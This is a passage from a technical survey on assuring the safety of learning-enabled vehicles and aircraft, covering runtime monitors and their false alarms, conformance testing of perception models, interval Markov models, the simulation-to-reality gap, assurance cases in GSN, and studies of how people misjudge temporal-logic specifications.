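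The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73 per cent) safe. In the logs of the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the predicted set, so the proof did not apply. The correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the roads, weather and perception networks were the same. Each controller takes the car to different positions, where the predicted sets may be better or worse, so a correction needs new tests when the controller changes, as a conformal bound does.

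In the 33 recovered scenarios, the car took 2.8 per cent longer on average than it did with exact positions, an average that excludes the 12 failures. In clear weather, where the car was safe without any correction, it took about 2.6 per cent longer, so most of the delay occurs even when the correction is unnecessary. The delay is small for a car that otherwise crashes in fog, but the 73 per cent recovery rate comes from a small set of deliberately difficult scenarios and cannot be used to predict a rate on real roads.

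### False alarms and the need for a safe fallback

The guarantees from Simplex and RSS are strong, and short enough for an assessor to check by hand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such a design as intended to limit the learned controller's authority rather than verify the controller. The drawbacks arise during operation and include interventions that turn out to be unnecessary.

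Even a very low rate of false alarms can be intolerable. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the car brakes hard unnecessarily about once every three hours. On a busy road, this endangers the car behind. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then misses more real dangers.

Simple guards also cover only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They recommend several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where a limitation system usually corrects the plant before the emergency shutdown is needed. In a car, a second learned system could steer round an obstacle early enough to make emergency braking rare. It would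 not need strong assurance, because safety would still depend on the emergency braking. They also suggest a set of simple guards for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range sensing with speed control on motorways. This would reduce false alarms, but would require a reliable way to tell which conditions the car is in.

All these designs assume that the system has something safe to do when the monitor intervenes. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a quadcopter can hover while it takes another measurement. An aircraft on its final approach can abandon the landing, but it still has to land eventually. A car that stops in a motorway lane to avoid one collision may cause another. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders. Pulling over would often be safer, but the car has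 to find a clear space and steer into it, so this fallback depends on the same kind of perception that the monitor has just rejected.

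## Checking that the model matches the deployed system

Nearly every safety claim described so far applies to the car only if a model of perception matches the real camera and network. Conformance testing checks this using data from the conditions in which the car will operate. How far a safety proof can be trusted therefore depends on this testing, which has to continue after the proof is finished because roads, cameras and software change.

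### Choosing the conditions and counting misses

The tester first needs a list of conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives one for an automated parking system by identifying the conditions that each of the system's abilities depends on. It then uses a risk analysis to pick measurable attributes, such as rain intensity or fog density, which favours conditions that can cause harm over ones that are easy to photograph. The list can still miss conditions that affect the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, warns that the limits of an ODD do not always match the limits of the data a network can handle. For example, an ODD that excludes rain would still include a wet road that reflects the sun an hour after the rain has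 stopped.

Suppose a tester takes 300 independent images in each of three conditions and counts the misses, which are percepts outside the set that M allows. The last column gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the miss rate.

| Condition | Misses | Measured rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0 in 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rain | 2 in 300 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Low sun | 12 in 300 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
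| All together | 14 in 900 | 1.6% | 2.4% |

If the safety argument tolerates a miss rate of 2.5 per cent, the pooled miss rate is within the limit, but the rate in low sun is far above it. The same can happen with positions on the road, which is why Hsieh and colleagues mapped coverage cell by cell. Separate limits require more data. A tester needs 299 images without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a single cell has a miss rate below 1 per cent. To have the same confidence in all 40 cells of their coarsest grid together, the tester needs 666 such images in each cell.

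The tester should set the limit, and decide what to do if a condition exceeds it, before looking at the results. The options are to collect more images, improve the network, enlarge M and repeat the proof, or remove the condition from the ODD. A team that sets the limit afterwards will be tempted to choose one the network already meets.

### From one image to a journey

The clear-day result looks perfect, but it still allows a miss rate near 1 per cent. At ten images a second, the car takes 100 images in ten seconds. If misses are independent, the probability of at least one in that time is

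1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

So a network with no misses in 300 test images might still leave the allowed set in most ten-second stretches of driving.

A single missed detection need not cause an accident, as the example of the wrong-sided percept showed, and most driving software keeps track of objects for a while after the detector loses them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each image had an independent 1 per cent chance of a miss, 14 misses in a row would practically never happen. But if the same 1 per cent came in bursts of 14, because glare lasts for more than one image, a burst would begin about once in 1,400 images, or every 140 seconds at ten images a second. Only about 7 per cent of ten-second stretches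 would contain the start of a burst, whereas 63 per cent would contain a miss if misses were independent, but any burst could be fatal if a stopped car were ahead.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect of such gaps. When the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds in highway driving, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. This was partly because the controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared.

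Testers therefore need video as well as isolated images, and should record how long misses last. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, generate missed detections for simulated driving tests with a two-state Markov chain. Separate settings control how often the software detects an object and how long each gap lasts, so an engineer can vary the length of the gaps alone. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades a missed detection by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second must brake at 3.3 metres per second squared to stop within 60 metres of first detecting an obstacle. If detection is delayed by 1.4 seconds, the car has only 32 metres left and must brake at 6.3 metres per second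 squared, which may be more than it can manage on a wet road.

A safety argument that uses such results must connect single-image error rates to dangerous sequences. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula for each condition that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the patterns of single-image errors that make it up. The formula may differ between conditions, which is sensible because misses in fog probably cluster differently from misses in clear weather.

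### An interval model built from counts

Peper and colleagues combine verification and conformance testing in one method. They demonstrate it on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task also used to test regional error bounds, and on a simple simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint.

For Mountain Car, they divide position and speed into 1,008 tiles and the network's position error into 11 bins. They place the car in each tile, collect 100 images and count how often each error occurs. For an error that occurs k times in m images, they calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, which is a range for the true probability that remains valid for small counts:

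lower limit = B(α/2N; k, m − k + 1)
upper limit = B(1 − α/2N; k + 1, m − k)

Here N is the number of bins, and B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters a and b. With α = 0.05 and 11 bins, an error that occurs once in 100 images has a range of 0.002 to 8.0 per cent.

These ranges replace the fixed probabilities in a Markov decision process, which makes it an interval Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain in which some moves are choices with no assigned probability. The choices arise here because each tile covers a range of positions and speeds, so a car in one tile may reach any of several tiles next. A model checker assumes the worst choice at every step and the worst probabilities within the ranges, and returns the lowest possible probability of a successful run. PRISM can do this, and so can Storm (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026,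 *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*).

The complete claim involves three quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| α | Chance of collecting data that lead to a model without the true behaviour | Images from the original environment |
| β | Highest probability of failure that the model allows | Model checking |
| γ | Probability that the system in a new environment falls outside the model | Images from the new environment |

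In a new environment, the confidence that a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β is 1 − γ instead of 1 − α. A smaller α widens the ranges, which makes the new system more likely to fit the model. But the model checker must then cover worse cases, so the guaranteed probability of success falls.

The stated α is too optimistic for the whole model. The formula divides it among the 11 errors in one tile but not among the 1,008 tiles, so the ranges for some tiles will probably miss the true value. To cover all the tiles at once by the addition rule, the engineer would also have to divide α by 1,008. The upper limit for an error seen once in 100 images would then rise from 8.0 to 14.7 per cent, which would weaken the safety bound. As written, the algorithm also calculates ranges only for errors that occurred in the data, although an error that never occurred in 100 images could still have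 a rate of 3 per cent.

### Validation in a new environment

To obtain γ, Peper and colleagues represent their uncertainty about the error rates in the new environment with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole lists of rates. At first, every list is equally likely. Each new image adds one to the count for the error observed, which concentrates the distribution around the observed rates. The program then draws many lists from the updated distribution, and the share that falls inside the model's ranges is the conformance confidence for the tile.

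Suppose there are only two outcomes, a detection or a miss, and the model allows a miss rate of up to 5 per cent in some tile. Before any images arrive, the confidence that the true rate is within that range is 5 per cent. It rises to 89 per cent after 2 misses in 100 images and to 97 per cent after 4 misses in 200, although the measured miss rate is 2 per cent in both tests. Low confidence may therefore mean that the network behaves differently in the new environment, which calls for a change to the system or its ODD, or merely that the tester has too few images, which calls for more testing. To help readers tell these cases apart, a report should give the number of images along with the confidence.

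In the waypoint study, the method separated the original environment from shifted ones perfectly. Four data sets from the unchanged environment had median confidences between 65 and 78 per cent, and all ten from shifted environments had medians of zero. But the shifts were very large. The agent reached its goal in every run without a shift and in at most 50.5 per cent of runs with one. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not say whether those environments fell outside the model. The original model guaranteed a success rate of only 58 per cent, so they would have left out a shift that cut the real rate from 100 to 70 per cent, even though an operator would want to know about it.

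For Mountain Car, the model guarantees a 99.91 per cent chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps from two starting states that Peper and colleagues report. This figure is no evidence that the network is good enough, because no perception error can make the car fail from either state. In both, the car is already on the final slope and moving at or near top speed. According to the benchmark's standard equations of motion, it reaches the goal within four steps even if the controller pushes it backwards all the way. Peper and colleagues also validated this model only on images with the same amount of noise as the original ones, so only the waypoint study tests a change of environment.

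Both models had complete coverage, since they contained all the behaviour seen in the real runs. Their tightness was poor, because only about a fifth of the transitions that appeared in either the model or the runs appeared in both. The guaranteed success probability also depended heavily on tile size. In a small experiment on the waypoint task, it was 3.6 per cent with tiles 1.0 units wide, 69.5 per cent at 0.75 and 99.98 per cent at 0.5. An assessor who receives a result for only one tile size should ask for the results at other sizes.

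### What the median hides

Validation produces a confidence for every tile, and Peper and colleagues summarise these values by their median. They argue that the minimum is a poor indicator because a few tiles with hardly any data can pull it close to zero. That objection is fair, but the median can be high even when almost half the tiles have zero confidence. If a taxiing system conformed well on the left half of a runway and not at all on the right, the median could still be high. Dangerous states, such as positions near the edge, are often a small minority, so the median is least informative about the states where failures begin.

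The median also does not satisfy the theorem that carries the safety claim to a new environment. That theorem requires the whole system to fit inside the model, with every tile inside its ranges at once. Peper and colleagues describe the minimum as the conservative choice, but even the minimum is too high. Each tile has its own separate distribution, so the probability that all of them fit is the product of the individual confidences. With 1,008 tiles at 99 per cent each, the median and the minimum are both 99 per cent, while the product is

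0.99¹⁰⁰⁸ ≈ 0.004 per cent

For the theorem to give 95 per cent confidence, the average tile would need about 99.995 per cent confidence. This would take far more data, or a model with far fewer tiles.

The median is still useful for detecting large shifts, since it separated them from the unchanged environment. To support a safety claim, a tester would do better to list the tiles that fail, with the number of images in each, and check whether the system can reach them. Peper and colleagues similarly suggest that future work concentrate validation on the states that matter most in the verification. The tester could also widen the ranges in the failing tiles to fit the new data and run the model checker again. If the safety bound hardly changes, the mismatch was harmless.

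### When the simulator is wrong

Most of the studies described so far checked their models only against simulated images. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something observed in simulation and its real counterpart. The gap may involve images, other road users or the vehicle's own motion.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this gap with a small car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of both. They tested two driving systems. One was a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, and the other located obstacles by lidar and planned a path around them. They compared simulation, real driving and a mixed method in which the real car drives while software adds virtual obstacles or lane markings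 to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or outside the lane.

| System and track | Real car | Simulation | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, same track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On these tests the simulator missed real failures of the lidar system. It also showed failures that did not occur in reality for the camera network, which had been trained only on real images. The team traced the lidar system's failures to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, and the difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

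The samples are small, and tests of a toy car indoors are little guide to how large the gap is for a full-sized one. By the formula for clean runs, eight clean runs rule out only failure rates above 31 per cent, so the simulated result for the lidar system was weak evidence anyway. Agreement was also good in the easiest scenario, where neither system failed in any setting. But the study shows that a simulator can be adequate for vehicle motion and misleading about perception, the part of the loop that most needs checking. Mixed testing looks like a good compromise for rare hazards, because an engineer can put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real camera without endangering anyone, although the pedestrian's appearance is still artificial.

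### Guarantees that allow for a limited shift

If real conditions differ from the tested ones by a limited amount, a weaker guarantee can still hold. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If runs fail with probability β in the simulator, and the distribution of real runs is within total variation distance δ of the distribution of simulated runs, then real runs fail with probability at most β + δ. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) applies this reasoning to reachable sets.

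Conformal prediction can make a similar allowance by using a larger error bound. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) cites a result that, to contain a share c of new errors, a bound has to contain a share c + δ of the calibration errors. In an example in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), the estimated distance δ was 0.129. An 80 per cent claim would then need a bound that contains 92.9 per cent of the calibration errors. A 95 per cent claim would need 107.9 per cent, which is impossible, so no finite bound supports it.

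The main difficulty is knowing δ. Estimating it takes data from the real environment, and an engineer with enough real runs can test the system on them directly. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) tests whole runs from the deployment conditions, and when there are no failures its result agrees with the formula for clean runs. The allowance for shift is perhaps more useful for working out how large a shift can be before a claim no longer holds. If the simulated failure rate is 0.1 per cent and the requirement is 1 per cent, the claim holds up to a distance of 0.009, which is very small. A developer who cannot argue that reality is that close to the simulator should not rely on the simulated figure.

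Some shifts depend on a quantity that the system can measure, such as traffic density in *When Environments Shift* (2026). The planner measures the density while driving, generates synthetic data for that value and calculates new error bounds, with an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real data. So far this has worked in simulation, and it covers only changes that someone anticipated and trained the generator to represent. Measuring traffic density would not detect a new kind of lane marking, for example.

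### Narrowing the operational design domain

If a condition fails its conformance test and the network cannot be improved in time, the developer should remove that condition from the ODD. In the automatic landing case, a program did this by discarding lighting conditions until the proof succeeded. In a separate experiment with 80,000 images, Li and colleagues discarded the conditions in which percepts were furthest from the truth. After six rounds, 62,638 images remained, measured coverage had risen from 85.9 to 89.1 per cent, and the sets that the contract allowed had become smaller. Narrowing the ODD can therefore improve both coverage and tightness, which enlarging the sets cannot do. However, it also means that the operator can use the system less often.

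As with the regional error bounds, the final figure should come from data that the search did not use. The system also has to recognise excluded conditions. A rule that excludes a certain sun angle at a certain brightness is of little use if the aircraft cannot measure them. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) builds the ODD from recorded data so that a monitor can check whether the system is still inside it. It rules out learned detectors because they would need their own training, assurance and ODD. Simple limits on measured quantities are easier to monitor, but they cannot follow an irregular boundary like the one for landing. An engineer could choose a simpler region inside the irregular one, excluding some safe conditions to make the limits clear.

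### After an update

Retraining the network invalidates its old conformance results, even if average accuracy improves, because errors may have moved to states where they matter more. The work this causes depends on the method. With a perception contract, the engineer can keep the contract and its proof and repeat only the coverage test. With an interval model, the engineer can use Peper and colleagues' validation method to compare the new network with the old ranges, as they would for a new environment. If the proof involved analysing the network itself, as with learned camera models, the engineer has to repeat the proof.

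Reusing the same test images for every version introduces another error. A network with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 images without a miss. If a team tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The team would then release a version that passed by luck, so the final test needs images that the team did not use to choose the version.

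A new controller can also invalidate the results, just as it can invalidate a conformal bound. Other road users may react to it too, which *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls an endogenous distribution shift. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) addresses the effect of the controller's own changes by updating it in stages. The method calculates how much each update can alter the system's path, and from this how much the error of a learned motion model can grow. Each update must keep that growth within a fixed budget, so the guarantee carries over from one version to the next. The method deals with errors in a motion model, and applying it to cameras would require a limit on how quickly perception errors change from one state to another. Neighbouring cells in the lane-keeping coverage maps sometimes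 differed sharply, which suggests that such a limit may be hard to establish.

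## Making the argument understandable to those who judge it

By this stage, the safety argument for a lane-keeping car contains a proof, a list of operating conditions and several sets of test results. People who took no part in the work must decide whether to accept the argument. They need explanations, but engineers use the word "explainability" for three different things, and a system can have one without the others.

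An explanation of a single decision shows why the car steered left at a particular moment. It may be a heat map of the pixels that most affected the network's output, or the recorded percept. If the log shows that the network placed the car half a metre right of centre when it was half a metre left, the network is at fault, not the controller.

An explanation of a model describes how something behaves in general. In a safety proof, the model that matters is the abstraction M. The coarsest version of M for lane-keeping has 280 numbers, which a patient reader could check.

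An explanation of the whole assurance argument shows how the proof, the tests and the operating conditions together support the claim that the car is safe. Even accurate heat maps for every frame the car has processed would not show how often the car leaves its lane.

Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, matches explanations to the people who use them. Developers mostly need to understand the whole model, so that they can predict bad behaviour and correct it. End users and accident investigators need explanations of individual decisions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add regulators and auditors, who work from the safety case itself. For the lane-keeping car, the needs might divide like this:

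| Who | What they have to decide | Explanation they need |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | What to change in the network, the controller or the ODD | The model, and where the network falls outside it |
| Assessor | Whether the evidence justifies the claim | The whole argument, and enough of the model to check it |
| Operator | Whether to use the car today, and how to respond to an alert | The limits of the ODD, and the decision behind the alert |
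| Accident investigator | What went wrong, and whether the argument had allowed for it | The decision, and then the assumption that failed |

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) noted that little research had examined what explainability contributes to safety assurance. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli) proposed a reusable structure for arguments about interpretability.

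### A small assurance case for lane keeping

An assurance case links a top claim to its evidence through a series of smaller claims. Most engineers who draw such arguments as diagrams use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists its six main elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes how the argument breaks a goal into smaller goals. A solution is the evidence for a goal, such as a test report. Context specifies how to interpret a goal or a strategy. An assumption is a statement taken for granted in the argument. A justification gives the reason for accepting a claim or a step.

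A case for the lane-keeping car could have this top goal: "While lane keeping is on, the car stays in its lane for 30 seconds in at least 99 per cent of runs." (A real target would be far stricter.) One context element places the lane edge 2 metres from the centre. Another defines the ODD as dry, straight, marked roads with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. The strategy is to combine a proof about the controller with measurements of the network, which gives three smaller goals:

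- If every percept stays in the set that M allows, the car stays in its lane. The evidence is the verification result, and the assumption is that the equations of motion describe the real car.
- Within the ODD, at most one run in 100 contains a percept outside that set. The evidence is a conformance test of 299 runs without a miss, which supports the goal with 95 per cent confidence.
- Lane keeping is on only within the ODD. The evidence is a test of the software that turns it off, which uses a rain sensor and calculates the sun's altitude from the time and place.

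The justification for the strategy is the substitution proof.

An assessor can read this case in a few minutes and say where they disagree. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) describe a method for organising the disagreement, and credit it to Hawkins and colleagues (2011). The safety argument stays as it is, and a separate confidence argument addresses doubts about it. Each doubt concerns the context, the evidence or an inference.

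The context may be vague. For example, it may be unclear whether "dry roads" includes a road with a wet patch under trees, which the rain sensor would not detect.

The evidence may be weaker than it looks. For example, the team may have made all 299 runs on one road in one afternoon. The verification result also applies only to the version of the controller the team analysed.

Doubts about inference are the hardest to notice, because every smaller goal can be true while the top goal is false. The cells missing from the lane-keeping model of Hsieh and colleagues would leave a gap between the smaller goals and the top goal even if the proof and the test were both correct.

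The top goal may also be wrong. It applies only while lane keeping is on, so a car that turned the function off one second before drifting out of its lane would satisfy it. Burton and Herd call this difference between what people intend and what they specify a "semantic gap". They attribute it to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and to handing decisions from people to machines that do not understand the context as people do.

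*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) aims to give autonomous systems assurance comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. Burton and colleagues claim only that extending conventional methods may partly achieve this.

### Keeping the case in step with the proof

A traditional assurance case only cites its proofs. One element of its diagram refers to a verification report that engineers produce separately. If they later change the controller, nothing prompts them to repeat the proof, and the diagram still cites the old one.

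In the method Yan and colleagues propose, engineers describe the robot's software in RoboChart, a modelling language based on state diagrams, and write each requirement in a restricted form of English with fixed templates. Software translates the requirement into a formal assertion, passes it to a suitable tool (FDR for sequences of events, PRISM for probabilities or Isabelle for theorem proving) and adds the result to the assurance case as evidence. Yan and colleagues applied this to four systems, including a robot that removes screws and the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle. If a requirement changes, a person has to rewrite it in the restricted English, but the remaining updates can be automatic.

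Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, plan to go further. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. When a PRISM property or result changes, their program regenerates the GSN argument, but engineers still have to link RoboChart results by hand. The plan also labels goals whose evidence will arrive only during operation. If a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, or if confidence in a goal falls below a threshold, the goal reopens for review. In the lane-keeping case, a burst of missed percepts on a sunny road would reopen the second of the smaller goals. So far, they have built only the part that works before deployment.

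These tools suit claims about control software better than claims about cameras, and automation could even hide a problem. If engineers retrain the network, the proof about the controller passes again and the case shows a result with today's date, although the conformance test is out of date. To prevent this, the case would have to link each conformance test to the network version the team tested, and reopen the goal whenever the version changes.

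### Whether people understand precise specifications

The first smaller goal depends on a formal requirement, and researchers often assume that people can understand such a requirement because it is precise. Signal temporal logic (STL), a common language for requirements on moving systems, shows why this is doubtful. Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet gave the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line and then required it to stay there. With y for the distance from the line, and a run of 30 seconds, this could be written

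G[10,30] (|y| ≤ 1.5)

where G means "at every moment between these times". Replacing G with F changes the meaning to "at some moment between these times". An aircraft that crosses the centre line after 12 seconds and leaves the runway after 15 satisfies the version with F. Both formulas are equally precise, and a tired reader could easily approve the wrong one.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people judge such formulas. The 62 participants included members of the public and specialists in formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind specification and proof. Each participant saw 30 cases of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a starting position and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether it allowed plans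 that lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

Participants were right in 45 per cent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

Most of the participants' errors were accepting specifications that allowed a loss. They misjudged these specifications more often than not, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An assessor who checked safety requirements this way would approve some that permit accidents.

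Translating the formulas into English or presenting them as decision trees, the form Astorga and colleagues chose for their perception contracts, did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants still preferred the English versions. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that called temporal logic interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

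Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, asked whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". A control group simply answered. The other groups had to draw three winning runs that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing run that met it before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software checked each run and rejected those that broke the specification. The times and scores below exclude eight people who gave up.

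| Group | People at the start | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 17 | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Draw examples, no feedback | 18 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Draw examples, with feedback | 16 | 40 minutes | 67% |

All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Four more people thought aloud during the task, and Hurley and colleagues analysed their results separately. The overall score of 65 per cent cannot be compared directly with the earlier study's 45 per cent, because that study offered three answers.

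Drawing examples took twice as long and helped little, perhaps because a few winning runs do not show that every run wins. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly accepted it had usually drawn runs that did meet it. They understood the rules well enough to produce three winning runs, but made the same mistake as someone who treats a few successful simulations as a proof. One participant had a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to lose and asking whether the specification would let it.

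This study did not clearly reproduce the bias towards accepting specifications, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid ones. However, Siu and colleagues found some support for the bias when they reanalysed data from students and researchers who judged whether single runs met a formula in a related logic. That task is easier, and those participants scored higher.

However, in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to ask formal questions about an agent's behaviour, and most understood the answers. An assessor, though, has to rule out every bad behaviour, which is much harder than asking to see a particular one.

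Neither of the STL studies tested professional assessors on a real safety case. Both used grid games in a single session, and many participants were novices. Siu and colleagues decline to predict how people would perform on real robots. Even so, the results should make engineers cautious about calling a model intelligible because it is short or written in logic. A good test of whether the linear pieces of Hsieh and colleagues or the decision trees of Astorga and colleagues are intelligible would be to give readers a faulty model and see whether they find the fault.

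Several proposals reduce how much people have to read. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show assessors the runs that only just satisfy a specification, because a faulty requirement is easiest to see there. For lane keeping, these would be the runs in which the car comes closest to the edge. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, to counter the habit of approving whatever they see. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), users label example runs as right or wrong instead of reading formulas, and software eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a language model that translates ordinary English into a formula and explains which part of the sentence each part of the formula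 represents. The explanation helps only if it is correct, and checking it still takes some knowledge of logic.

### Whether a simple system has to be a worse one

If people struggle with short formulas, they cannot be expected to understand a network with millions of parameters. One response is to build simpler systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Rudin also argues that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary.

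Burton and Herd mention a case that supports her advice, an earlier safety argument that Burton and colleagues built for a simple machine-learned function. The argument was convincing and comprehensive because they could establish the relevant properties of the function and its environment with high certainty.

The opposing argument is that powerful systems cannot have explanations that are both simple and faithful. According to *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post on assurance, Rao (2025) proved that an explanation simpler than a model must disagree with it on some inputs. Rao derived from this that no regulatory framework can guarantee unrestricted capability, simple explanations and low explanation error at once. The post argues that several official rules, including the transparency duty in the EU's AI Act, overlook this.

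Rudin and Rao agree about explanations added afterwards. They leave open how much capability using a simple model sacrifices, which depends on the task. The lane-keeping car's controller receives two meaningful numbers, distance and heading, and can steer with a one-line formula, so Rudin's argument fits it well. The network is different because nobody has a simple rule that could replace it.

Rao's result also leaves room for simple abstractions in safety proofs, because it applies only to explanations that give one answer for each input. An abstraction such as M gives a set of answers, so it can be far simpler than the network and still always include the network's output. The three aims still conflict, but engineers can choose to accept larger sets rather than incorrect ones.

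The result also does not show on which inputs the explanation and the model disagree. An explanation of a lane-keeping network could be wrong only for images that no camera would ever take. The post therefore recommends that an assurance case state how faithful the explanation is, on which range of inputs, and how operators would notice if the inputs left that range. A coverage test within the ODD and a monitor for the ODD's limits provide much of this information. The case should also state what the explanation is for, since a heat map good enough for an accident inquiry may not be good enough for a decision in traffic.

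### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. They start from the claim that it is safe and look for supporting evidence, which makes it easy to overlook evidence against it. A second reader should correct this, but doing so is often difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers know less about the system than its developers do, and may spend so much effort finding the argument that they comment only on its presentation. If reviewers also tend to accept what they are shown, as participants in Siu and colleagues' study did, a second reading may add little.

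The usual reply is to make doubts part of the case. An extension of GSN lets anyone attach a defeater, which is a reason to reject some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, 12 misses by the network in 300 low-sun images count against the claim that misses are rare. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that all 299 test runs took place on one road. Those who wrote the case then have to answer the defeater, change the system or narrow the claim.

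This helps only if somebody tries hard to find defeaters. A team that writes its own can choose ones that are easy to answer, so its answers are much stronger evidence when outsiders look for the defeaters. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for exceptions for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, are better at finding flaws in formal requirements than logicians or the public.

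### False confidence from scores

Some methods give each claim in an assurance case a numerical confidence and combine these into a score for the top claim. Burton and Herd object that the inputs are uncertain and depend on judgement. Combining the inputs also magnifies small differences between them. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true, and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the combined figure is about 60 per cent. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure of each, it is about 90 per cent. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 95 or 99 per cent sure of a claim.

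Herd has since worked on a partial answer to his own objection. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, replace the single score with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, these are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
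uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence at all, uncertainty is 1. With 50 pieces of evidence for a claim and 50 against it, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. A single score would be 50 per cent in both cases, although the first calls for more tests and the second for a better system.

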